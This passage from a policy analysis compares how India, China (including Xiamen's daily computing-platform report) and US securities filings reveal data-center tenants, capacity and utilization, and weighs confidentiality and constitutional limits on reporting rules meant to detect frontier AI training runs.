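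A mandatory survey could give the US government its first regular figures on the power used by domestic data centers, but regulators might not be able to use them to look for AI training. US statistical agencies often promise to use companies' answers only for statistics. If EIA makes that promise for this survey, federal law would prevent it from giving a company's answers to BIS for enforcement.

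The bills in Congress described earlier would not supply tenants' names either. Under the Remote Access Security Act, BIS could ask for a foreign customer's name on a license application, but an American AI developer that rents a building in Texas would never have to apply.

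## India's customer-record order and China's rules for hosting companies

Since 2022, India has required data centers to keep records on all their customers, Indian or foreign, large or small. The companies hold the records until the government asks for them. China licenses the companies that host other firms' computers and connects their security systems to its own. One Chinese city has also designed a daily report that gives each customer's name, how much computing it rents and how busy its GPUs are each hour. The report comes closer to tenant disclosure than any of the American or European rules, though it is unclear whether anyone has to file it.

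### The seven details in India's order

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government agency that handles cyberattacks, found that companies sometimes lacked the information it needed for its investigations. Its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act*, dated April 28, 2022, therefore set record-keeping rules for data centers, cloud providers, companies that rent out virtual private servers, and virtual private network (VPN) services, which hide a user's internet address by passing the traffic through another computer. Each must register seven details about every customer and keep them for at least five years after the customer leaves.

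CERT-In wrote the list for online accounts, so some items fit a lease poorly. The right-hand column is inferred from what a landlord normally knows.

| Detail to record | What a wholesale landlord could enter |
|---|---|
| Validated name | The tenant's name, from the lease |
| Period of hire, with dates | The term of the lease |
| IP addresses allotted to or used by the customer | Those the landlord supplies; the tenant would have to provide the rest |
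| Email address, IP address and time of registration | Little of use, since lawyers negotiate the lease |
| Purpose of hiring the service | Whatever the tenant states, such as "cloud services" |
| Validated address and contact numbers | From the lease |
| "Ownership pattern" | The tenant's legal form and its key managers |

None of these details measures capacity or utilization, so the file for a tenant with 100 megawatts would look much like one for a tenant with a single rack.

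CERT-In did not define "data centre", so a colocation landlord would be wise to assume that its facility counts as one. CERT-In's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022* exempts companies' internal VPNs but does not exempt landlords.

Because the order covers both landlords and cloud providers, an investigator could follow a chain of rentals from one company's files to the next. If the chips INF Tech used in Jakarta had been in a rented hall in Mumbai, the landlord would have recorded Indosat as its tenant, and Indosat would have recorded INF Tech, with the dates and stated purpose. The US proposal of January 2024 would have covered neither company.

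The records would be less helpful if the customer were a shell company. According to the FAQ, "ownership pattern" covers only whether the customer is an individual, a partnership, a company or something else, with brief details of its managers. It doesn't include a list of shareholders. A landlord could therefore comply without finding out who owns its tenant, which makes the order weaker on this point than the US proposal.

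The order also does not explain how a data center should validate a name. Its list of acceptable documents, such as passports and driving licenses, is in a separate clause on cryptocurrency companies.

### When CERT-In can ask for the records

CERT-In can order a company to provide information to help respond to or prevent cyber incidents. It can set the deadline and the format, "up to and including near real-time". Anyone who fails to comply risks up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 100,000 rupees (about $1,300 in 2022), or both. The fine would be trivial for a company with a large data center, but the prison term might matter more to its managers.

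The FAQ is milder than the order. In it, CERT-In wrote that it did not intend to collect information continuously as a "standing arrangement" and would ask case by case after incidents. It promised to use the penalties reasonably and only when a company had deliberately failed to comply. Only an official of deputy-secretary rank or higher can request a company's computer logs.

These assurances don't bind the government. The FAQ says that it is not a legal document and does not change the law, and Conventus Law pointed out that officials might not apply its concessions uniformly. If CERT-In wanted a live feed from a data center, the text of the order would give it some basis for requesting one, as long as the request concerned cyber incidents.

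That condition would probably prevent CERT-In from asking every landlord for a list of its largest tenants to find AI developers. The FAQ defines a cyber security incident as an adverse event that breaks a security policy and leads to a result such as unauthorized access or loss of service. CERT-In's list of reportable incidents includes attacks on AI systems, but training a large model is not an incident, however capable the model is. But if an AI system had broken into someone's network, CERT-In could ask who had rented the machines it ran on.

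According to the order's FAQ, the duty to report an incident overrides any confidentiality clause in a contract, because the Information Technology Act takes precedence over anything inconsistent with it. The same reasoning would presumably apply if CERT-In demanded customer records from a landlord whose leases require confidentiality.

#### Computer logs

The order also requires companies to log activity on all their information and communications systems and keep the logs for a rolling 180 days, which is the closest it comes to requiring utilization data. If a cloud provider schedules its customers' jobs, these logs might show when a long job started and stopped. CERT-In's examples are mostly security records, such as firewall and web server logs, and it leaves the choice of logs partly to each industry. A landlord's logs would cover its own systems but not its tenants' machines.

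Under the two retention periods, a year after a training run the provider would still have to know who the customer was and when it rented the machines, but it could have deleted every log of what the machines did.

### Objections and the government's response

Most of the public argument was about VPNs. Many VPN companies promised customers that they kept no logs, as The Quint reported, so obeying the order would have meant giving up a selling point. Several, including ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN, removed their servers from India in 2022. Global Voices' *India pushes for storage of private data using technology built for anonymity* (2022) reported that the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, objected on privacy grounds and called on the government to recall the order.

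Stored records can also leak. Conventus Law argued that the order might cause more privacy violations, because companies would hold personal data they had not needed before. This objection is strong for a VPN with millions of individual users but weaker for a wholesale landlord, which has a handful of corporate tenants and already keeps their leases.

The government replied, in part, that India needed the records. The Internet Society (2022) described the order as an attempt to address serious recent problems with cybercrime and stolen data. In the FAQ, CERT-In said the order did not affect individuals' right to privacy, because the agency would not routinely collect the data and companies already had to protect it.

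On June 27, 2022, the day the order was due to take effect, CERT-In postponed enforcement for small and medium-sized businesses in its *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022). It also postponed the requirement that data centers, cloud providers and VPNs of every size validate their customers' details. The government's press office, PIB (2022), explained that smaller firms needed to build the capacity to comply.

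Conventus Law also suggested reducing the burden by requiring incident reports only above some level of impact. India already uses a threshold of 5 million users to impose extra duties on social media companies. A threshold for customer records, such as one megawatt of reserved power, would be just as easy to write and would spare data centers from validating thousands of small accounts.

It is unclear how many Indian data centers keep the records, or how often CERT-In has asked to see them. Some VPN companies took the order seriously enough to leave, but their departure is little evidence of how landlords responded, because a landlord can't move its building to Singapore and keep serving Indian users from there, as a VPN company can with its servers.

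### What licensed hosting companies report in China

In China, a company needs a telecommunications license to sell data center services, according to the law firm Han Kun's guide *风起“云”涌，互联网数据中心（IDC）不可不说的“秘密”（二）*. The central government issues the license to companies that operate in more than one province, and provincial authorities issue it to the rest. A company that runs a data center only for itself does not sell these services, so an AI developer training in its own data center would apparently not need this license.

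The license gives the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) its leverage. CBL's *China Internet Services Market Regulations*, a translation of a circular that MIIT issued in January 2017, lists three things that an applicant must have:

- a process for filing website registrations, IP addresses and domain names
- a platform for managing its resources
- an information security management system.

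MIIT also required companies that already had licenses to build security systems and connect them to the government's. Those that missed the deadline would fail their annual license review. China Justice Observer's *Notice on Cleaning Up and Regulating the Internet Access Service Market* lists the circular as in force nationwide.

China's ministry, each province and each company have their own security systems. USITO's *MIIT Regulates Internet Information Security Management Systems* summarizes the rules for running them, which mainly concern finding illegal websites and content. A company must keep access logs and supply them within two hours of a lawful request, whereas India's CERT-In sets a deadline with each request.

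There is little public evidence of what customer information the government receives through these systems. The circular requires companies to file network addresses, but it doesn't list what they must report about each customer or rack. MIIT left such details to technical standards. One of them, listed in a catalog as *YDN2248-2011 English PDF*, covers server hosting and the leasing of space, so the system was not just for cloud providers. A later standard, listed as *YD/T 2406-2017 English PDF*, sets out how to test the systems and the interface between them.

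Network addresses would reveal little about AI training. The accelerators in a training cluster mostly exchange data with each other, so a cluster with 40,000 of them could operate with very few public addresses, while a web-hosting company may need thousands for its customers' sites.

#### Limits on subleasing

The 2017 circular also bans hosting companies from subleasing IP addresses, bandwidth and other network access to anyone who would use them to run another hosting business. Telecom carriers must check what their customers do with these resources and refuse to supply unlicensed hosting companies.

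The ban could make it easier to find the end user. In the earlier Saudi example, the cloud company's customer list named a reseller but not the companies that rented from it. A reseller in China would need its own license and network connection, so the authorities would at least know it was in the hosting business. But the ban does not mention accelerators, and a customer could presumably let another company use its machines without calling it hosting.

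Carriers must also keep user records for every private international line they lease. If INF Tech used such a line to reach the chips in Jakarta from Shanghai, its carrier should have a record of it.

#### Protecting customers' data

MIIT's more recent rules aim to protect customers' data. A circular it issued in January 2025, summarized in China Law & Practice's *Circular on Strengthening the Protection of the Security of Customer Data* (2025), requires data centers to safeguard their customers' training datasets and to specify in contracts who is responsible for protecting what. Data centers also need a system for managing customers by category, so that they can give each the right level of protection.

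The attached guidance, *互联网数据中心客户数据安全保护实施指引* (2025), distinguishes between server hosting, data storage, and computing services such as model training. A hosting company is mainly responsible for the safety of the building. MIIT therefore recognizes that hosting companies and cloud providers have different access to their customers' work. China could use the same categories to decide which questions each company answers in a tenant report.

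### China's computing-power platforms

China also collects data on computing capacity for an economic reason. Some companies can't get enough of it while machines elsewhere are idle, according to *算力互联公共服务平台发布，数字经济产业再添助力* (2024), an article on a Chinese financial news site. In July 2024, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, launched a national platform to match buyers with sellers. Users can look up how much of each provider's capacity is currently in use, and the number and performance of its GPUs and servers.

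This platform is closer to a marketplace than to a regulator's register. It can show that a provider has rented out most of its 2,000 GPUs, but the article doesn't mention customers' names. A provider with one large customer on a long contract would also gain little from advertising there.

#### Xiamen's daily report

Xiamen, a port city in Fujian province, has designed something more detailed. Xiamen Computing Power Scheduling Service Platform's *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025) is a technical manual for computing centers that send data to the city's platform. Every day, a center would report:

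- each accelerator's brand, model, speed and server
- each customer's name, company registration code and industry
- the computing each customer rents, split between Chinese and Nvidia chips
- the total computing sold and the total still available
- 24 hourly readings for each customer of how heavily it used its GPUs, processors, memory, storage and network.

The manual also covers the submission of contracts, apparently with a code for what the customer will use the computing for.

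This report includes the tenant's name, allocated capacity and utilization, which are all three parts of a tenant report. It goes directly to the city government's platform, so officials don't have to wait for an incident before requesting it.

Unlike BIS in its October 2024 rule for data centers abroad, Xiamen defined one of its measures. The term could mislead outsiders, because the "usage rate" for a whole center is the share of its capacity that is leased, measured in computing power instead of megawatts. The manual uses a slightly different Chinese word for the hourly figures and doesn't define it, but those figures probably measure how much of the time the chips are busy.

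A regulator would also need to correct the capacity figures. The manual does not specify which number format to use when reporting a chip's speed, and if the manufacturer gives a range, the center enters the highest value.

The manual is written for data centers whose operators run the machines themselves, so a colocation landlord could not fill in this form. Even a provider of bare-metal machines might have to ask its customers for the hourly readings.

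#### Who takes part

It is unclear whether computing centers in Xiamen have to connect to the platform. The Xiamen Municipal Government's *关于加快推进智能算力发展和应用的通知* (2024) calls for unified scheduling of the city's public AI computing and offers subsidies totaling up to 50 million yuan a year. Companies that spend at least 50,000 yuan a year on qualifying computing can get back up to half. To check their claims, the city would need to know who rented what, which may be one reason for the detailed customer data.

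Xiamen's computing capacity is also small by the standards of frontier training. The city had 2,660 petaflops (2.66 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second) of public capacity in April 2026, more than 80% of it in one center, according to the Fujian Provincial Government (2026). The total equals about 1,060 of the accelerators at Abilene, counting 16-bit operations. If all of it were used to train one model, with 40% going to useful arithmetic, reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take almost three years.

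Other Chinese data on utilization comes from voluntary schemes. For example, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2022) invited data centers to apply for a national "green data center" label, which is based partly on how fully they use their racks and computing capacity.

It is uncertain how much of China's AI computing capacity was in use in 2025 or 2026. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) still lists mismatched supply and demand among the industry's constraints. Any national percentage would be hard to interpret without knowing whether it counted chips that were rented, as Xiamen's usage rate does, or chips that were running workloads.

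### A training run under each system

The table compares the Indian order with the two Chinese systems for which the most detail is public.

| | India's order | China's hosting license | Xiamen's platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Name, address, legal form, managers and purpose | Websites and network addresses; other details unclear | Name, registration code and industry |
| Allocated capacity | None | Unclear | Computing rented, by type of chip |
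| Utilization | None, except what logs happen to show | None known | Hourly, for each customer |
| Where the data goes | Stays with the company until CERT-In asks | Systems linked to the province and the ministry | To the city, every day |
| Binding? | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

Suppose a cloud company rents a hall from a landlord, fills it with 40,000 accelerators like those at Abilene, and rents them all to an AI developer for 90 days. If the accelerators averaged 40% of their peak speed, the developer could perform about 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

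In India, the landlord would have the cloud company's name on file, and the cloud company would have the developer's name, the dates and perhaps "machine learning" as the purpose. Neither file would distinguish this customer from a student who had rented one GPU for the same 90 days. CERT-In would need to know about the training run already, and have a reason connected to cybersecurity, before asking for the files. But the names would still be on file five years later, which could help identify who had trained a dangerous model.

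Under the Chinese licensing system, the ministry would get the hall's network addresses and the identity of the licensed cloud company. It might also learn the developer's identity, depending on what the technical standards require.

If the cloud company reported in Xiamen's format, its first-day report to the city would list the developer's name next to 100,000 petaflops. Over the 90 days, the city would also receive 2,160 hourly readings of the developer's GPU use. Hourly averages are too infrequent to show the one-second rhythm of training that Kimpson and colleagues looked for, but they could show whether the load rose and fell with the working day, as it might for a service with mostly local users, or stayed flat for weeks. In the manual's invented sample data, one customer's GPU use falls to 48% at five in the morning and climbs to 95% by ten.

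A flat load would not prove that the developer was training a model, since the developer could be filling quiet hours with other work. An official who mistook the readings for the share of useful arithmetic would also overestimate the amount of computation. Even so, the city would learn which company to question while the training was still going on.

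## What leases and securities filings already reveal about tenants

Companies listed on American stock exchanges already publish some of the information that Xiamen's format covers, including the names of large customers and how much they have agreed to pay. They publish it because investors want to know how much losing one customer would hurt the company. These filings can help test a common objection to tenant reports, that tenants' names are too sensitive to disclose.

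### The 10% rule and redacted contracts

Under US accounting rules, a public company must disclose when a single customer supplies 10% or more of its revenue. It must report the amount and the business segment that earned it, but it doesn't have to name the customer. Companies under common control count as one customer, so a customer can't avoid the threshold by signing through several subsidiaries.

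Until 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, required a company to name any customer that provided more than 10% of its revenue if losing that customer would seriously harm the business. The SEC then replaced this rule with a general duty to describe any dependence on certain customers if it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company can now decide whether investors need the customer's name or whether a description such as "investment-grade hyperscaler" is enough.

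Public companies must also file their most important contracts, including any on which the business substantially depends. Since 2019 they have been able to redact passages without asking the SEC first, provided the passages are not material and the company treats them as private. They must mark each redaction, and SEC staff can ask for the full text. A regulator could handle tenant reports similarly, with a redacted version for the public and a complete one for officials.

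### CoreWeave's customers

CoreWeave rents out accelerators, mostly in buildings that it leases. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, Microsoft supplied about 67% of its revenue in 2025, and no other customer reached 10%. CoreWeave also named OpenAI and Meta as companies that it expected to become significant customers. Under orders signed in September 2025, OpenAI committed to pay up to about $6.5 billion through May 2031, and Meta up to about $14.2 billion through December 2031.

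In its accounts for the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) listed only a "Customer A" with 45% of revenue and a "Customer B" with 20%, and warned that the letters may refer to different customers in different filings. Customer A can still be identified as Microsoft, because it supplied 72% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and only Microsoft reached 10% for that year as a whole. Customer B might be OpenAI, Meta or another company. CoreWeave did name both OpenAI and Meta in the risk section of the same filing, where it also disclosed a new commitment from Meta worth up to about $21 billion.

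CoreWeave's managers are just as selective when they speak to investors. In the *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), they named Meta and OpenAI but described another company, which had just signed its sixth contract, as "a leading hyperscaler".

#### From dollars to accelerators

These commitments are in dollars, so a regulator would have to guess how much computing they buy. OpenAI's $6.5 billion, spread evenly from September 2025 to May 2031, is about $131,000 an hour. That would rent about 65,000 accelerators at an assumed price of $2 an hour each, or 33,000 at $4. CoreWeave may also deliver the machines gradually, which would give OpenAI fewer at first and more later.

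CoreWeave reports its power capacity only for the company as a whole. CoreWeave's *2Q26 Results* (2026) lists 51 data centers with over 1.5 gigawatts of active power, and about 3.7 gigawatts under contract. If all its customers paid the same price per megawatt, Customer B's 20% of revenue would correspond to roughly 300 megawatts. Nobody outside the company knows whether customers do pay the same price, or which of the 51 data centers Customer B uses.

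Revenue is also a poor guide to utilization. About 98% of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026 came from committed contracts, so it mostly reflects how much capacity customers have reserved, not how much they use.

A customer can also pay for a frontier training run without reaching the 10% threshold. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) puts CoreWeave's revenue at $3.661 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A customer that paid $360 million that quarter would have stayed just below the threshold. At the prices assumed above, it could have rented between 41,000 and 82,000 accelerators. On the earlier assumptions for Abilene, 40,000 are enough to pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 29 days. CoreWeave could have hosted a training run of that size without the accounting rule requiring it to mention the customer, even as "Customer A".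 A bigger company, such as Amazon or Microsoft, could rent a far larger cluster to one customer without the payments reaching 10% of its revenue.

### Applied Digital's tenants

Applied Digital, a Dallas company that designs, builds and runs data centers, is one of CoreWeave's landlords. Its tenants sign leases of about 15 years. The table is based on Applied Digital's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to May 2026. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

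| Campus | Tenant, as described | Power for computers | Rent over 15 years | Rent per megawatt per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris Forge 1 | CoreWeave | 400 MW | $11.0 billion | $1.83 million |
| Polaris Forge 2 | Investment-grade hyperscaler | 200 MW | $5.0 billion | $1.67 million |
| Polaris Forge 3 | High investment-grade hyperscaler | 300 MW | $7.5 billion | $1.67 million |
| Delta Forge 1 | High investment-grade hyperscaler | 300 MW | $7.5 billion | $1.67 million |
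| Delta Forge 2 | High investment-grade hyperscaler | 210 MW | $5.2 billion | $1.65 million |

A landlord can publish a tenant's identity and allocated capacity, which are two of the three parts of a tenant report, although the landlord names only one of its tenants.

When Applied Digital (2026) announced the lease at Delta Forge 2, it said this was the third campus in a row for the same customer. One unnamed company has therefore leased Polaris Forge 3, Delta Forge 1 and Delta Forge 2, a total of 810 megawatts. That is 57% of Applied Digital's contracted capacity and nearly as much as the whole Abilene campus has for computers. Only a handful of companies fit the description of an American cloud company with a high credit rating and also need that much power.

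The company also places these three campuses only in its "northern" or "southern" region, though it gives the nearest towns in North Dakota for the first two. Their locations will probably become known anyway, since construction sites of this size need permits and are visible from space.

Most of the buildings aren't finished, and only about 100 of the 1,410 megawatts were operating at the end of May 2026. Applied Digital expects to deliver Delta Forge 2 in the first half of 2028, so it told investors about the site at least 17 months ahead. Under BIS's proposed rule for large clusters, companies would report their plans for only the next six months.

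#### What the rent and the megawatts leave out

The leases are "take-or-pay", meaning the tenant owes rent whether or not it uses the space. If a tenant left a hall empty for a year, the landlord's revenue would be the same. The difference would show up only in the tenant's power meter readings, which landlords don't usually publish.

Regulators can't identify AI tenants by their power capacity either. Applied Digital also hosts a cryptocurrency miner at two older sites totaling 286 megawatts, more than it has leased at either Polaris Forge 2 or Delta Forge 2. A regulator that ranked tenants by power alone would place the miner above a cloud company with tens of thousands of accelerators.

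The name on a lease can also change. CoreWeave reorganized in March 2026, and the leases for two of its buildings at Polaris Forge 1 now belong to a subsidiary called CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII. Applied Digital has agreed in principle to assign the third lease to a CoreWeave subsidiary once that subsidiary has an investment-grade credit rating. CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII includes the parent's name, but other subsidiaries have names that don't identify the parent, so a tenant report should always include the ultimate parent.

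### Where the public record stops

Applied Digital names CoreWeave as the tenant at Polaris Forge 1, and CoreWeave names Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta as customers, but an outsider can't tell from these disclosures which customers use the campus. At the same power per chip as in Abilene, 400 megawatts could supply about 194,000 accelerators. Only CoreWeave's own records would show whether they all go to one AI developer or are divided among fifty companies.

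Filings reveal less about private companies. A landlord that has no publicly traded shares or bonds generally doesn't have to file accounts or leases with the SEC. If a private landlord rented to a private cloud company, both might publish nothing. An AI developer that trains in its own building has no lease or outside customer to disclose, however large the building.

Some companies are also both landlords and tenants. Applied Digital owns about 96% of ChronoScale, a cloud company that rents space from other landlords and sells computing to AI developers. CoreWeave owns 20% of a joint venture that is developing a campus in New Jersey, manages the property for it, and has signed a 15-year lease there. CoreWeave could end up writing the landlord's report on its own tenancy, as Meta could at Hyperion.

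### Are tenants' names too sensitive to report?

Developers and operators argue that openness can tip off competitors and affect negotiations over tax breaks, according to *Transparency*, a data center policy guide by the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the technology industry. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had signed a nondisclosure agreement about it.

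CoreWeave's experience suggests that naming customers does limited damage. It has repeatedly named its largest customers, with contract values and end dates, and they have kept signing. Its backlog of contracted revenue grew from $104.2 billion in mid-2026 to about $132.5 billion in the third quarter, EconoTimes reported. A competing landlord would surely find rents more useful than names, and Applied Digital has published enough for anyone to see that CoreWeave pays about 10% more per megawatt than the unnamed hyperscalers do, probably because it is a riskier tenant.

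This evidence has a bias, though. Some customers may have let CoreWeave name them because they liked the publicity, while the companies that insisted on anonymity may have had more to lose. A developer that is still buying land, for example, has a good reason to hide its identity, since the seller would raise the price for a trillion-dollar company. That reason is much weaker after everyone has signed. A regulator could therefore ask for tenants' names when leases are signed, not during negotiations.

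A public filing also exposes a tenant far more than a confidential report would. A tenant that accepts being named in a filing every competitor can read has little reason to object to a few officials seeing the same name. Applied Digital leaves some hyperscalers unnamed in its filings, which shows only that those companies preferred not to be named in public.

The AI Now Institute goes further and wants the names published. Its proposals would require developers to name every company in a project, including shell companies, financiers and end users, and forbid them to withhold the names as trade secrets. It cites commissioners in Mooresville, North Carolina, who refused to support a $30 billion project because they didn't know which company was behind it. Residents who live next to a data center have a reasonable claim to that information. But a regulator that only wants to find frontier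 training can do that with confidential names, and would probably meet less resistance.

### What a confidentiality clause allows

Data center leases usually include a confidentiality clause. Typically, neither side may reveal the lease terms, and a cautious tenant may extend the clause to cover its name, its power use and the layout of the hall. The clause normally lets the landlord share this information with its lawyers, lenders and auditors. It also exempts disclosures that the law requires.

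Under that exception, the landlord must usually warn the tenant before disclosing anything, if the law allows it, so that the tenant can go to court or ask the authorities to keep the information secret. The landlord may then usually disclose only what the law requires.

Large cloud companies make similar promises about the data that customers store with them. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Amazon discloses this data only to comply with the law or a binding government order, and Microsoft only in response to valid legal process, such as a subpoena. The companies treat business records, such as a customer's name and the number of machines it rents, differently from stored data.

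Suppose a regulator writes to a landlord and asks for the names of its five largest tenants. No law requires the landlord to answer, so the exception doesn't apply, and the landlord would need permission from each tenant. A landlord that answered without it could be liable for damages or lose a customer worth billions of dollars. The safest reply is no, even if the landlord doesn't object to sharing the names. A survey based on such letters would be most likely to miss the tenants that value secrecy most.

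If a binding rule requires the landlord to report the same five names, it can notify each tenant and then report without their permission. No tenant can punish it by moving to a competitor, because the competitor has to report too. Landlords that don't mind reporting may therefore prefer a mandate to a request.

The rule's wording matters because the landlord may disclose only what the law requires. If the rule lists "tenant's legal name, megawatts reserved and monthly average power drawn", the landlord knows exactly what it may send. If the rule instead required "a description of customers' utilization", as BIS did in its 2024 program for data centers abroad, a tenant could argue that the landlord had disclosed more than the law required. The rule could also specify that one notice covers all future reports, so that landlords don't have to repeat it every quarter.

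Because BIS's program was voluntary, a customer could have argued that the law didn't require the applicant to make the disclosure. The applicant would have been wise to get its customers' consent first.

A legislature can avoid these disputes by stating that the duty to report overrides any contract, which is how India's CERT-In interprets its own law. It can also seek the information directly from tenants, as Germany does.

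### Harms and safeguards

The harm depends on what leaks and who gets it. A tenant's name could be harmless while an hourly record of its power use reveals its plans, or the reverse.

| Information | To a rival | To a supplier | To an attacker | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's name at a given site | Where a company is expanding, and with which landlord | Whether it is still looking for space | Where its models may be stored | Restricted access, with names and addresses in separate files |
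| Allocated capacity | The largest model it could train | How many chips and how much power it will need | Which sites are most valuable | Ranges in anything published |
| Utilization over time | When a training run starts and ends, and how fast demand is growing | Whether it is short of capacity and will pay more | When an interruption would do the most damage | Delay and aggregation, and no more detail than the regulator needs |

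Publishing a tenant's power capacity as a range would withhold little useful information from the public. Readers could still tell from an entry of "200 to 400 MW" that the tenant could pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations within weeks. A rival planning its own campus would learn less from that entry than from what Applied Digital already discloses.

Utilization figures suit delayed publication because they quickly lose their value to rivals. If a developer finishes a training run in March and releases the model in June, a rival that saw the drop in power use in April would have two months' warning of the release. After a year, the figures would no longer give that warning. But the regulator needs them sooner if it wants to ask questions while a run is under way, so the delay should apply only to publication.

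Aggregate figures can reveal one tenant's capacity when another tenant's is already public. If a regulator published only the 1,410 megawatts that Applied Digital's three large tenants have leased in total, the tenant with 200 megawatts could subtract its own figure and CoreWeave's public 400, and learn that the remaining tenant has 810. The EU requires at least three sites for some of its published averages, but a similar minimum of three companies per total wouldn't protect the other two if one had already published its own figure. National totals for dozens of tenants would be safer.

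Regulators have to protect tenant names mainly by restricting who can see them, because names can't be reported as ranges or averages. Laws such as the Defense Production Act and the EU's data center regulation already forbid officials to publish certain company information, but they can't prevent theft. If hackers broke into the regulator's database, the ranges and delays used on the public website would no longer help, and only information the regulator had chosen not to collect would be safe. That is a strong reason not to collect hourly readings from every hall when monthly averages would be enough.

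Officials could also misuse the reports to trade shares. CoreWeave got 45% of its revenue from one customer in early 2026. If its reports showed that this customer had left half the machines it rents idle, investors who found out might expect the customer not to renew, and CoreWeave's share price could fall sharply. The regulator's staff would need the same trading restrictions as others who handle inside information.

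Companies may also exaggerate the harm from disclosure. The AI Now Institute mentions a lawsuit in Oregon filed to keep a newspaper from seeing how much water a Google data center used, on the grounds that the amount was a trade secret. A regulator could ask a company that wants stricter confidentiality for a field to explain who would gain from seeing it, and how.

### Lu on what the US Constitution permits

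Even a well-protected report could be challenged in American courts. Lu examines whether the government may make cloud companies report on their customers' computing. Customers might invoke the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, to protect their data. The cloud companies might invoke the First Amendment, since freedom of speech includes the freedom not to speak.

#### Searches

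Whether the Constitution protects a customer's information depends largely on whether the customer has kept it private. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that callers had no constitutional right to privacy in the numbers they dialed, because the telephone company received and recorded those numbers for ordinary business purposes. Lu argues by analogy that how much computing a customer buys and the logs of its use are probably unprotected too.

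Encrypted data is different because the customer has deliberately locked the provider out. The Supreme Court has also become more protective of digital information. In *Riley v. California* (2014), it required warrants to search a suspect's phone, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it declined to treat a phone's location history like the dialed numbers in *Smith*. Lu concludes that customers can reasonably expect privacy for encrypted training data in the cloud, but notes that the courts haven't settled this.

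The Fourth Amendment restricts a cloud company only when the company acts as the government's agent. Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report the images they discover but not to search for them, and several appeals courts have held that platforms that search voluntarily are not government agents. Lu considers BIS's January 2024 proposal similar because it required providers to report the foreign training runs they knew about but not to look for more. A rule that ordered providers to inspect training data would be much more vulnerable to a Fourth Amendment challenge.

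Two appeals courts have ruled that the government needed a warrant to open files that a platform's software had flagged but no employee had looked at, while two others have allowed such searches without one. If a cloud company used a classifier to flag training runs and forwarded every alarm without reviewing it, officials might need a warrant to look at any protected data behind the alarm.

#### Compelled speech

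Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial commercial information, as long as the requirement is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Lu thinks a requirement to disclose a customer's name, or the fact that a training run used a certain amount of computing on a certain date, would easily pass this test.

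Lu expects courts to examine a disclosure duty more strictly when it requires opinions, because the provider can't be sure its judgment is right. BIS's proposal covered models with "potential capabilities" for malicious cyber activity, so a provider might have had to judge what a model could do and which uses counted as malicious.

A requirement to build a way around encryption would be even harder to defend. In 2016, the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone by other means before the court had fully settled the dispute. Courts have treated some computer code as speech. Lu argues that a cloud company forced to write a backdoor would contradict its own public promises of privacy, and that the order would probably fail because it would expose every customer's data to find a few dangerous projects.

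#### Does this apply to landlords?

Lu's argument about cloud companies' business records applies at least as well to landlords. A landlord already knows the tenant's name, reserved megawatts and monthly power use, and reporting them requires no judgment. The debate over encryption is mostly irrelevant here because the landlord has no access to the tenant's data.

The lease may even help the government. Lu writes that courts disagree about whether people give up privacy by accepting terms of service, partly because hardly anyone reads them. But a tenant's lawyers negotiate a lease line by line. If they accepted an exception for disclosures required by law, the tenant would struggle to argue that it never expected such a disclosure.

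Two other demands on landlords would be more doubtful. One is for entry to leased space, where the tenant has strong rights and the landlord generally can't consent to a police search. An order to open a tenant's hall and clamp probes around its power cables would look much more like a traditional search than a request for last month's meter reading would.

The other is very detailed metering. Kimpson and colleagues needed at least two power readings a second to detect training, far more than a landlord needs for billing. A landlord that installed such meters only because the government told it to might become the government's agent, and the readings would reveal what kind of work the tenant was doing. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that Naperville, Illinois, was conducting a search when its meters recorded households' electricity use every 15 minutes, but that the search was reasonable.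 Tenants would have a weaker case because a data center is not a home, but much finer readings would also reveal more.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotel owners had no opportunity to object to a neutral decision-maker before complying. A rule that requires landlords to report their tenants should give the landlords that opportunity, particularly if it lets officials demand extra records between the regular reports.

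#### Objections to Lu's limits

Some scholars would give the government more power. Orin Kerr, a law professor whom Lu cites, has argued that encryption doesn't create a right to privacy. He compares it to writing in code or in a foreign language, and the Fourth Amendment has never prevented the police from translating what they lawfully hold. Lu answers that a modern encryption key is practically impossible to guess, so encrypting a file is closer to locking a box. Other commentators think purely functional software is not speech. On that view, the government could order a company to write decryption code without violating the First Amendment, though the order might still violate the Fourth.

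The argument is also weaker because the recent Supreme Court cases concern individuals. The justices protected phone records in *Carpenter* partly because people need a phone to take part in modern life. An AI developer that leases 100 megawatts has chosen its landlord, hired lawyers and entered an industry that governments are beginning to regulate. Judges may well have less sympathy for it, even if its training data includes other people's medical or financial records.

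Companies could argue that Lu is too confident about factual reports, because *Zauderer* was about a lawyer's advertising and a confidential filing to a regulator isn't an advertisement. Lu replies that several appeals courts have since applied the *Zauderer* test well beyond misleading advertisements, and that national security is a substantial enough reason for a light reporting duty.

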